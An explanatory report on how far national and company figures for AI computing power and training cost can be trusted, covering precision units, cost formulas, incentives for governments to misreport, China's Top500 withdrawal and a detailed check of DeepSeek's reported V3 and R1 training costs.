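# How reliable are self-reported national figures on AI computing power and training cost?

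## What do countries and companies report about AI computing power and training cost?

Compute is the computing power used for artificial intelligence. To train an AI model, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs), and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good. Some governments publish a total for the compute in their country, and some developers publish what a model cost to train. Both calculate their own figures. Outsiders still use these figures to compare countries, judge export controls on chips and, in some proposals, decide what a state would owe under an international AI agreement.

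### Four quantities

Press coverage often confuses four different things, including a country's stock of chips and the compute used in a training run. The stock is a measure of capacity, the number of calculations per second that all the country's AI chips could do at full speed. Training compute is the total number of calculations that went into one model. A country can own a large stock of chips without ever having trained a large model.

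The cost of a model can be measured in two ways. Final-run cost covers only the price of the chip time for the training run that produced the released model. Development cost is everything the developer spent to create the model, including failed runs, experiments, data, staff and hardware. Either can truthfully be reported as what the model cost, but they can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Units and precision

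The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a training run is measured by the total FLOP it uses. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI models and chips, calculates in *Estimation* that training the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Its estimate for a 2020 image model is about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, more than a thousand times as much.

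Countries report their total computing power in EFLOPS, or quintillions (10^18) of operations per second, as China does in its official totals. This unit doesn't specify how precise the numbers in each operation are, which matters because chips process shorter numbers much faster. A chip can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits (the formats FP64, FP32, FP16 and FP8). Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits, while AI training and use can work with 16 or 8.

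The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, shows how much this matters. NVIDIA, its designer, lists a different peak speed for each format, shown in the table in trillions of FLOP per second. "Tensor cores" are the parts of the chip that multiply large grids of numbers. "Sparsity" is a feature that doubles the listed speed, but only for networks in which many of the values are zero in a regular pattern (NVIDIA, 2022).

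| Number format | Ordinary peak speed | Peak speed with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, standard circuits | 34 | – |
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | – |
| FP16, tensor cores | about 990 | 1,979 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The same table gives the national total in EFLOPS for a hypothetical country with one million H100s, because a million chips at one trillion FLOP per second each make one EFLOPS. The country's statistics office could publish 34, 67, 990, 1,979 or 3,958, and each number would match the manufacturer's specifications. Even if the office used only formats common in AI, it could quadruple its total without adding a chip by switching from FP16 speeds without sparsity to FP8 speeds with sparsity. A total in EFLOPS is therefore hard to use if the precision isn't stated.

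Epoch AI partly addresses this by converting chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). Its *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's ordinary peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e. Counting chips can give a very different total from counting H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that China had legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a weakened Nvidia chip, equal to 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. It estimated that 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips were equal to roughly 499,000 H100e, or 0.77 each.

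The unit is still a proxy based on paper specifications. It ignores memory and software, and accounting for them can reverse a ranking. The H20 scores 0.15, but ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model to users because of its high memory bandwidth.

### From parameters to dollars

Two formulas connect a model's size to its chip time:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

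GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed per hour × utilisation)

Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. The model does one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, called the active parameters. Epoch AI counts only the active parameters for these models. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training, does the same but adds a correction for the computation used to choose which parameters each token goes through.

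A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into the model's calculations. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large training runs.

Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for any one token, and 2 trillion training tokens.

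- The training compute is 6 × (10 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- An H100 at FP16 has a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP per second, or 3.56 × 10^18 per hour. At 40% utilisation, 1.42 × 10^18 of that is useful.
- The run therefore takes about 84,000 GPU-hours. A thousand H100s would finish it in three and a half days.
- At an assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the final-run cost is about $210,000.

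Most of the uncertainty in real estimates comes from a few of these inputs. The cost rises to $281,000 if utilisation is 30% and falls to $169,000 if it is 50%. If the developer trains in FP8 at the same utilisation, chip time halves to 42,000 hours and the cost falls to $105,000, but training compute stays at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP (Epoch AI's database does not adjust for precision). An outsider who did not know that the model was a mixture of experts and counted all 100 billion parameters would overestimate the cost tenfold, at $2.1 million.

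The hourly price is also a choice, because a developer that owns its chips pays no rent and a rental price is then only a convention. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) compares two ways of setting the price. One uses historical rental rates from cloud companies. The other spreads the hardware's cost over its working life, charges the run for the hours it used, and adds 23% for networking, plus the cost of energy. Neither method covers the rest of the project. Suppose the invented developer used four times as much chip time on experiments and failed runs as on the final run, and spent $3 million on staff and data. Its development cost would be just over $4 million, about nineteen times the cost of the final run.

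### Who reports what

China publishes national totals. Its industry ministry has put the country's AI computing power at 1,882 EFLOPS, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. The *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index* (2021), from the state think tank CAICT, gave 135 EFLOPS for 2020, but only a little over 40% of that was AI computing and the rest was ordinary computing. The two totals therefore can't be compared to calculate a growth rate.

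The United States publishes no national total. Private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it by different standards, according to The Star. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), Federal Reserve staff added up Epoch AI's list of known AI supercomputers, which covers an estimated 10 to 20% of world capacity, and got about 1,401 EFLOPS for the United States in July 2025. The same list gave 359 EFLOPS for China, which the staff treated as a lower bound. The US sum isn't comparable with the Chinese ministry's higher figure of 1,882, because the sum comes from a partial list of machines while the ministry's figure is meant to cover the whole country.

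The US government is closer to collecting official data on electricity use than on compute. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) launched voluntary pilot surveys of energy use at data centres in March 2026, covering 196 companies in three regions. In November it proposed an annual survey of every data centre of one megawatt or more, which would have about 1,400 filers according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The proposal is open for comment until 26 January 2027. Power use gives a rough idea of how many chips a site could run, but doesn't show how many it has.

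Even with good data, "a country's compute" could mean the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own or the chips its companies use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found about three quarters of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China, but warned that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because many are open to remote customers. In ChinaTalk's estimate for China, about a million of the 2.8 million H100e are in other countries, and Chinese firms use them over the internet.

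Developers choose what to disclose, and some disclose nothing about parameters, tokens, chip type or GPU-hours. When developers do give these figures, the two formulas can estimate training compute with little doubt. Epoch AI therefore grades its estimates by confidence. The best should be right to within a factor of 3 in either direction, the middle group to within a factor of 10, and the most speculative to within a factor of about 31. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the speculative group because it depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

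### Why the numbers matter

American export controls use performance thresholds to limit which chips China can buy. The think tank IFP describes the H20 as a downgraded chip that Nvidia designed to fit under those thresholds. Whether the controls work depends on how much compute China has despite them, and ChinaTalk's 90% range for that is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, which is wide enough to support quite different policies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that regulators also increasingly use training compute to identify models of potential concern. Some proposals for an international AI agreement would scale each state's duties to its AI capacity. Under such a treaty, an error in a national total would change that state's duties, and negotiators would have to decide whether to measure performance in FP16 or FP8.

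### False, narrow or misread

A reported figure can mislead in three ways, and each calls for a different check.

Reported GPU-hours can be false. If the hypothetical developer above had reported 20,000 GPU-hours instead of 84,000, doing 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in that time would require 169% utilisation at FP16, which is impossible, or 84% at FP8, which is far above the usual range. An outsider could detect the false figure this way only because the developer reported its parameters and tokens truthfully. If it had also understated its tokens to match, the figures could be consistent, and an outsider would need other evidence, such as how well the model performs for its supposed size.

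A reported figure can be true but cover only part of the total. The $210,000 in the example is correct as the cost of the final run, but it would badly mislead anyone budgeting for a rival model. The $5.6 million that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its V3 model is also only the price of chip time. The national total of 135 EFLOPS in CAICT's white paper left out personal computers and phones. It helps to check what a figure's definition excludes, which careful publishers often state in the small print.

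Others can also misread a reported figure. The "6,000 times" in The Star's headline comes from dividing the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS by the speed of the Chinese machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The ranking uses a test in FP64, as Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* explains, whereas the ministry used a lower-precision format for AI. The article says that the two are not directly comparable, and reports that the ministry's total would shrink to roughly 120 to 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard. That would cut the ratio to between 400 and 700. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the ranking lists only individual machines whose owners submit them, and Jack Dongarra, one of its founders, told the *South China Morning Post* in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced ones. The 6,000 ratio is therefore not evidence for or against the ministry's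 total.

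## Why would a government or company misreport its AI capacity?

A government will want to declare fewer chips if it has to pay for each one, and more if it is trying to impress investors or worry a rival. The likely direction of an error therefore depends on how people will use the figure, and a country can have good reasons to inflate one figure while hiding another.

### Reasons to understate and to overstate

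A treaty that increased a state's obligations with its AI capacity would give the state a reason to declare fewer chips. Export controls also give institutes and companies a reason to underreport. A Chinese institute that publishes the speed of a new machine may attract the attention of American officials, who can stop US firms from supplying it. A company that trained a model on chips it wasn't allowed to buy has to either leave them out of its account or admit to using them. A state may also want to keep the speed of its machines secret for military reasons. Woo (2024) reported in *The US-China Supercomputer Rivalry* that faster supercomputers can help a country develop nuclear weapons and other military technology.

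Large numbers bring prestige. Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) noted that some people treat the Top500 ranking as a measure of a nation's technological prowess. A high total can also convince a rival that its export controls have already failed, and the rival may then give up on them. Companies raising money want investors to think they have plenty of chips, and local officials want to meet the targets their superiors judge them on.

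Developers can also benefit from misreporting training costs. A developer may understate them to look efficient, or because it used banned chips and wants to report fewer GPU-hours. It may also overstate them to convince investors that nobody can catch up cheaply. DeepSeek has a motive to look efficient, whether or not its $5.6 million figure is accurate.

### A simple model

Suppose a state has true capacity C and declares D to a treaty body. It pays a duty t on each declared unit. If it understates, inspectors catch it with probability p and it pays a penalty F. On average it gains by understating when

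t(C − D) > pF

A state gains by under-declaring its computing capacity if the duty it avoids is greater than the penalty it should expect. In an invented example, a state has 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), the duty is $100 a year per H100e, the fine for under-declaring is $400 million, and the chance of being fined is 10%. If the state declares only 1.5 million H100e, it avoids $50 million in duties and expects to lose $40 million in penalties, so it comes out $10 million ahead. It would break even if the chance of being fined were 12.5%.

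If p is constant, the state could declare nothing, avoid $200 million, and expect to lose only $40 million. In practice, inspectors would find a large gap more easily than a small one. Suppose instead that p is the square of the share the state hides, so that hiding a tenth carries a 1% risk and hiding half carries 25%. The state now does best by hiding 500,000 H100e, a quarter of its stock, which saves $50 million against an expected penalty of $25 million. If it hides a million, the expected penalty cancels out the saving. Doubling F to $800 million halves the amount it does best to hide, to 250,000 H100e, but doesn't reduce it to zero, because hiding the first few chips carries almost no risk.

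Outsiders' uncertainty also keeps the probability of detection, p, low. If China had 4 million H100 equivalents and declared 2 million, the declared figure would still fall within ChinaTalk's 90% range.

A state can also gain by overstating its capacity. If each declared unit brings a reward b, in prestige or investment, overstating benefits the state when b(D − C) > pF. If each declared unit carries both a duty t and a reward b, the incentive depends on which is larger. No treaty currently imposes a duty on China's declared computing power, so for the national total, t is only the risk of a foreign reaction, while b includes prestige and success against domestic targets.

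A government can often raise its reported computing power without lying, by measuring it in a lower-precision number format. Inspectors would find no false statement, so I expect governments to change definitions before they invent numbers.

### Thresholds

Many rules apply only above a certain size, which changes who has a reason to lie. Suppose the treaty replaces the duty per chip with a flat charge of $60 million a year for every state with at least 1 million H100e, while the $400 million penalty and the rule for p stay the same. The table shows what each state risks if it declares just under 1 million H100e.

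| True capacity (millions of H100e) | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Most profitable declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | – | – | 0.9 |
| 1.05 | 0.2% | $1 million | just under 1 |
| 1.3 | 5% | $21 million | just under 1 |
| 1.6 | 14% | $56 million | just under 1 |
| 2.0 | 25% | $100 million | 2.0 |

Every state with a stock between 1 million and about 1.63 million declares nearly the same number, and no state declares a number just above the threshold. The largest state reports honestly because it would have to hide half its stock to get below the threshold. Greece had this kind of incentive when it understated its budget deficits, because the euro area limited deficits to 3% of GDP.

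An outsider could look for declarations clustered just under a threshold, but a cluster doesn't prove that anyone lied. States can also stay under a threshold by buying fewer chips or renting them abroad, much as Nvidia stayed under American export limits with the H20 chip. The test also needs many declarations. It might work for a few thousand data centres, but only a handful of countries have enough compute to be near any threshold that matters.

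### How much a motive proves

Nearly everyone who publishes a figure on AI has some interest in it, so a motive to misreport is only weak evidence of misreporting. Suppose that one figure in five is false, and that 90% of those who publish false figures have a motive to misreport, as do 70% of those who publish true ones. Knowing that a publisher has a motive then raises the chance that its figure is false from 20% to 24%. Strong evidence of misreporting has to be hard to explain if the figure is true, such as a machine that appears in research papers but not in a supposedly complete declaration.

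### China's targets and its idle data centres

China's central government has given officials computing targets to meet. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, set yearly targets for 2023 to 2025. Total computing power was to reach 220 EFLOPS, then 260, then 300, while the share of AI computing was to rise from 25% to 35% and the number of AI computing centres from 30 to 50. The ministry's plan for 2026 to 2030 sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026). That is more than five times the 1,882 EFLOPS the ministry reported in April.

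The glossary of the 2023 plan equates one EFLOPS with about 500,000 mainstream server processors but doesn't specify a precision. An official who was short of the target could therefore have reported meeting it by counting operations at a lower precision. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* puts China's computing power at 268 EFLOPS by 2024, about 3% above that year's target. A result this close to the target could mean that officials adjusted their figures, or that they built what the plan asked for.

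The evidence about what officials built is better. Reuters (2025) found in procurement documents that state investment in data centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Four sources estimated that these centres were running at only 20 to 30% of capacity. Local governments had cancelled over 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments expected the state to buy the computing power, and tended to build without considering real demand.

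AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), which summarises an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, gives similar motives. By 2024, local governments and companies had announced more than 500 AI computing centres and finished at least 150. The national plan's target was 40, though that count may use a different definition of a centre. Many of the companies and investors had little experience with AI and wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans.

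Officials also wanted political standing. A national programme to move data centres to the west of China, where power is cheap, gave poorer provinces a way to attract investment and raise their GDP. Shaanxi wasn't one of the programme's hubs, but The Strategist reports that it built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. President Xi Jinping eventually rebuked local leaders, asking whether every province had to develop AI and computing power and warning them against investing hastily and then abandoning the debts.

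Local and central officials can have different incentives, which a model that treats a government as one person misses. A local official gets the credit for a large project and may have moved to another post before anyone notices that it is empty. The central government is left with the waste and a national total that it cannot easily check.

The reporting is good evidence that officials had reasons to build too much, but weak evidence that they overstated what they had built. Idle chips still count towards capacity, so a total in EFLOPS should include them. If a province has 100 EFLOPS in centres that run at 25% of capacity, it is correct to declare 100, although anyone who takes that figure for the amount of computing done will overestimate it fourfold. None of these accounts describes an official declaring computing power that didn't exist, as Chinese officials once inflated their fish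 catches. To show that, someone would have to find registered centres without chips, or the same chips counted in two provinces' totals.

China's state planner has started to require a purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use before it approves a data centre project, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. These rules should discourage empty buildings, but they may also give local officials a new reason to exaggerate how busy their data centres are.

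### Why China left the Top500 and came back

Chinese institutions used to be keen to appear on the Top500, but their fastest machines later stopped appearing there. Accounts differ on when this happened. Jon Peddie Research (2026) dates the last Chinese benchmark submission to 2019, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts the halt at around 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) puts it at 2023.

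Sources agree more on why China would keep its fastest supercomputers off the Top500 list. In 2019 the US government blacklisted five Chinese supercomputing organisations, which barred American firms from selling them chips. Jack Dongarra of the Top500 told the *Wall Street Journal* that China had faster machines than the best American ones but kept them off the list because Beijing feared tougher action, according to Asia Financial. Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers* reports that his Chinese colleagues had told him they weren't permitted to submit. A scientist in China gave the same explanation for the 2022 list in the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, and blamed worsening relations with the United States.

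*ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a slide from a supercomputing conference in June 2026 on which James Lin, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, matched Chinese entries on the Top500 to institutions on the blacklist. If an institute can lose access to American chips because it appears on the Top500, publishing a speed carries a penalty, much like t in the model.

Tom's Hardware points out that two very fast Chinese supercomputers, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, appeared in papers competing for a major supercomputing prize but never on the Top500. The list therefore understated China's capacity. But submission is voluntary, so the institutes that didn't submit their machines made no false declaration. Most American cloud companies don't submit their largest machines either, even though they have no sanctions to fear. Chinese entries may also have fallen partly because fewer machines were built.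 According to DIGITIMES, the number of listed machines made by the Chinese manufacturer Inspur probably fell because the company was blacklisted in 2023.

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that China returned in June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place at 2.198 EFLOPS. LineShine runs on Chinese-designed processors, so Washington has fewer suppliers to cut off. Publishing its speed was therefore less risky than it would have been for a machine full of American chips, and it brought at least as much prestige. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* reports that Dongarra heard another explanation, that the designers felt free to enter the machine because the project had no government money. Lockwood heard that they had to fight Chinese bureaucrats for permission, which would suggest that the scientists wanted recognition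 more than the state did.

LineShine's designers still withheld some details. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists the machine's peak speed in four number formats but notes that the designers haven't stated the processor's exact model, its manufacturer or how it was made. American officials would need those details to target the supply chain. TOP500 (2026) reported no other big system from China in its next list, published in November.

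LineShine also shows that it can be misleading to assume a figure is false because someone had a motive to misreport it. Shenzhen officials had promoted the machine as proof of Chinese self-reliance, with a target speed of 2 EFLOPS. Jon Peddie Research cautioned at the time that no benchmark supported this figure. The benchmark result was later 10% higher than the target.

### The critics' own interests

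People who dispute these figures have interests too. If DeepSeek really trained a strong model for a few million dollars, rival laboratories have to explain to their investors why they spend so much more. Chip sellers have a similar problem. AIwire reported that the efficiency of DeepSeek's models had reduced demand for large data centres. Both groups would benefit if the true cost were higher. But export controls may give a chip seller the opposite interest. If it has lost sales in China, it would like governments to believe that China has plenty of compute without its chips and that the controls hurt only the seller.

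Consultancies sell forecasts, and sometimes produce them with partners who benefit from high ones. For example, The Star cites a projection by the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that China's AI computing power would grow by 46% a year between 2023 and 2028. Inspur would sell more servers if customers believed the projection.

American supercomputing laboratories can benefit from a Chinese lead. Lin argued at the conference that LineShine would alarm the US government into giving the Department of Energy more money for supercomputers, and Lockwood agreed. Dongarra works part-time at Oak Ridge, one of the department's laboratories, so his statements about faster Chinese machines could help his employer. But those statements are also consistent with public research papers on OceanLight and Tianhe-3.

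Advocates of export controls would like to show that the controls work. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that China hoped to convince the world the controls were useless. He also said LineShine wouldn't make the top five if the big American cloud companies submitted their machines. That is hard to test while those companies stay off the list, but the published results support his broader point that LineShine isn't a leading AI machine. It came fourth on the Top500's mixed-precision test, which is closer to AI work, with 7.92 EFLOPS, less than half the 16.7 achieved by the American machine El Capitan.

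A company that publishes a false cost figure risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, but a commentator who wrongly accuses it of hiding chips will rarely face any consequences, especially if the accusation is too vague to disprove. An accusation is easier to assess if it includes a number of chips, a date and a source.

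## Was DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost false?

The figure was probably not false. It is the price of chip time for one training run, and the chip time DeepSeek reported is about what a model of that design should need. Most of the well-known objections concern things DeepSeek never included in the figure, such as how many chips the company owns. The weakest part of the claim is the amount of training text, which outsiders know only from DeepSeek.

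### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3 and described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips.

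| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Price at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from the 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension, in which it learns to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns it into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, so the claim to check is the number of GPU-hours. The same run would cost $4.2 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour and $8.4 million at $3.

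Right after giving the total, DeepSeek noted that it covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. The excluded cost could be large. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's engineers tried each new technique on small models and then briefly on large ones before the one full run. To test 8-bit training, for example, they trained models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. If they trained the larger one, with about 21 billion active parameters, on a trillion tokens in each of two number formats, that comparison alone would have taken 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 8% of the compute for V3's pre-training.

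DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the table has no line for training that teacher.

### The $294,000 for R1

R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, is V3's base model with reinforcement learning added. In reinforcement learning the model attempts problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek gave no cost for this at the time. It did so in September 2025, when *Nature* published Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with the cost in the supplementary information. The long version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the breakdown:

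- R1-Zero, a first version trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 512 H800s for 198 hours, or 101,376 GPU-hours.
- R1 itself took the same 512 chips for about 80 hours, or 40,960 GPU-hours.
- Creating example answers for the model to learn from took about 5,000 GPU-hours.

The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 each. CTV News, which carried a Reuters report, mentioned only the 80 hours on 512 chips, which comes to about $82,000 at the same rate. Most of the difference is the cost of training R1-Zero, whose answers DeepSeek used as training material for R1.

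The $294,000 also excludes the cost of training V3, the base model on which R1 was built. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that cost as roughly $6 million. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compared the $294,000 with OpenAI head Sam Altman's statement that training his company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That comparison leaves out about 95% of the chip time used to train R1 and its base model. The two costs DeepSeek disclosed, for V3 and R1, total $5.87 million.

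DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to prepare for R1 with experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. It gave no hours or price for the A100s, but with those experiments included, even R1's reinforcement learning cost more than $294,000. According to CTV News, this was the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning A100s, which the United States barred Nvidia from selling to China in October 2022. Owning them doesn't show that anyone broke the rules, because High-Flyer had bought 10,000 in 2021, before the ban, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

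Outsiders can only roughly check R1's training cost. Before DeepSeek disclosed it, Epoch AI guessed about $1 million, assuming that each of some 8,000 training steps used 1,024 questions with 64 answers to each. It took these numbers from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them its biggest source of uncertainty. They were probably much too high. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a related run on a smaller model in which each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, or 512 answers instead of 65,536. If R1-Zero's run was similar, it needed only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, and the reported 101,000 GPU-hours would mean a utilisation of around 1%. On these assumptions the reported hours look high, even though reinforcement learning wastes a lot of chip capacity because the model has to write its answers one token at a time.

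### How the price of a run became a company's budget

V3's cost attracted little public attention until R1 came out a month later. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which cut the company's value by almost $600 billion. Four days later Patel and colleagues disputed what they described as the popular view, that DeepSeek was so efficient that the industry no longer needed more compute. They pointed out that the new models were already pushing up the price of renting H100s.

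DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run of V3. Many people read the "$6 million" in the headlines as the cost of building a rival to OpenAI, and compared it with the billions that American laboratories were raising, which pay for much more than final runs. A fairer comparison is with the final run of a similar American model. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at tens of millions of dollars, though they gave no source. On that basis V3 was several times cheaper, which is impressive but doesn't show that the industry had overspent a thousandfold.

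### Checking the GPU-hours

DeepSeek disclosed enough for outsiders to check its reported GPU-hours using the two formulas for training compute and chip time. Epoch AI did this shortly after R1 came out.

1. **Parameters.** DeepSeek published the model itself, so anyone can count them. V3 has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and every expert has three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. That makes about 653 billion parameters, nearly all of the 671 billion.
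2. **Training compute.** 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
3. **Duration.** 2,664,000 GPU-hours on 2,048 chips is 1,301 hours, or about 54 days. Epoch AI rounded this to 55.
4. **Utilisation.** At an assumed FP8 peak of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips could have done 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. The model's own calculations were about 23% of this.

The chip time DeepSeek reported implies a utilisation of 23%, which is on the low side. If DeepSeek had left out chip time, the utilisation would have looked suspiciously high. Epoch AI concluded that nothing suggested DeepSeek was underreporting, and that the puzzle was why the run had been so expensive.

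The likely answer is the time it takes to move data. V3 sends each token to eight experts in each of those layers, and most of the experts sit on other chips. Epoch AI calculated that just delivering the tokens to their experts would take more than 11 days if everything went over the slower network between servers. The results then have to travel back, and training requires further exchanges to correct the model's parameters, so communication alone could have taken longer than 55 days. DeepSeek avoided this by calculating while the data was in transit and by making a token's experts more likely to be close together.

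Epoch AI wrongly assumed that the H800s were the slower version, which plugs into an ordinary server slot. Zhao and colleagues later reported that DeepSeek uses the faster SXM version. Zhao and colleagues also calculated utilisation differently, by counting attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the text, which the simple formula leaves out. They used the chip's 16-bit peak, although much of V3's training was in FP8. The table shows how much these choices matter.

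| Operations per token | Peak speed assumed (trillion FLOP per second) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 222 billion (6 × 37 billion) | 1,500 (FP8, slower H800) | 23% |
| 222 billion | 1,979 (FP8, SXM) | 17% |
| 222 billion | 989 (16-bit, SXM) | 35% |
| 250 billion, with the attention the model needs | 989 (16-bit, SXM) | 39% |
| About 280 billion, with attention to later tokens too | 989 (16-bit, SXM) | 44% |

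All five rows describe the same run, so a utilisation figure means little without the peak speed and counting method used. None of the five figures is close to the 80 or 90% that would suggest missing hours. For comparison, Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for pre-training when it estimates other developers' spending.

An outsider who knew only V3's design and token count, and assumed that the chips ran at 30 to 50% of their 16-bit peak, would predict 1.8 to 3.1 million GPU-hours for pre-training. At $2 an hour, that is $3.7 to $6.2 million, a range that includes DeepSeek's figure of $5.3 million.

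The additional data from Zhao and colleagues also fits. They reported that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days. They gave each chip's speed as 385 trillion FLOP per second, which implies 250 billion operations per token, matching the number elsewhere in their paper. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because they work for DeepSeek and a careful company would make sure that invented numbers agreed.

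### Other checks on the same figure

Press (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Texas, used general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* for the compute that a model of a given shape needs. He estimated that training V3 would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and called the agreement with DeepSeek's 2.8 million "remarkably good". His cost estimate was only $2.9 million because he assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour.

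Press's estimate agrees with DeepSeek's figure partly by luck, because two errors in it offset each other. He assumed that DeepSeek did most of the training on passages of 32,000 tokens, which overstates the computation needed for attention. V3 only reached that length in the extension stage, after pre-training. He also counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation, while chip makers count them as two, which lowers his estimate. Correcting both errors gives about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.4 million GPU-hours at the chip speed he assumed. DeepSeek's reported pre-training hours are about a fifth lower, and a somewhat faster chip speed would explain the gap. If the token count is right, the check still makes it very unlikely that DeepSeek understated its hours tenfold.

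Anyone with enough chips could also time the training directly, since V3's design is public. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists settings for running it on H100s with Nvidia's training software, including a communication tool that DeepSeek released. This test would measure tokens per second without guessing the utilisation. H100s have faster links than H800s, so the result would give a rough lower limit for the hours DeepSeek needed.

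Nvidia's internal records don't independently confirm DeepSeek's figure for GPU-hours. John Moolenaar (2026), who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, quoted them in a January letter to the US commerce secretary, which said Nvidia staff had written that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. The sentence he quoted is almost word for word from the abstract of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it. The letter also describes extensive technical help with development from Nvidia's engineers, and DeepSeek's $5.576 million includes nothing for their time.

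### The token count

All of these checks depend on DeepSeek's reported figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens. Suppose DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens, used 5.3 million GPU-hours, and then halved both numbers in its report. The calculated utilisation and tokens per day would be the same, but the final run would have cost about $10.9 million.

The published model doesn't show how much text went into it, and DeepSeek hasn't released the text. Epoch AI accepted DeepSeek's figure because it was in line with those for other models of that size. Press noted that a common rule of thumb, 20 tokens for every parameter, gives 13.4 trillion tokens for V3. But he applied the rule to all 671 billion parameters, when only 37 billion are active at a time, and developers often train on far more tokens than the rule gives.

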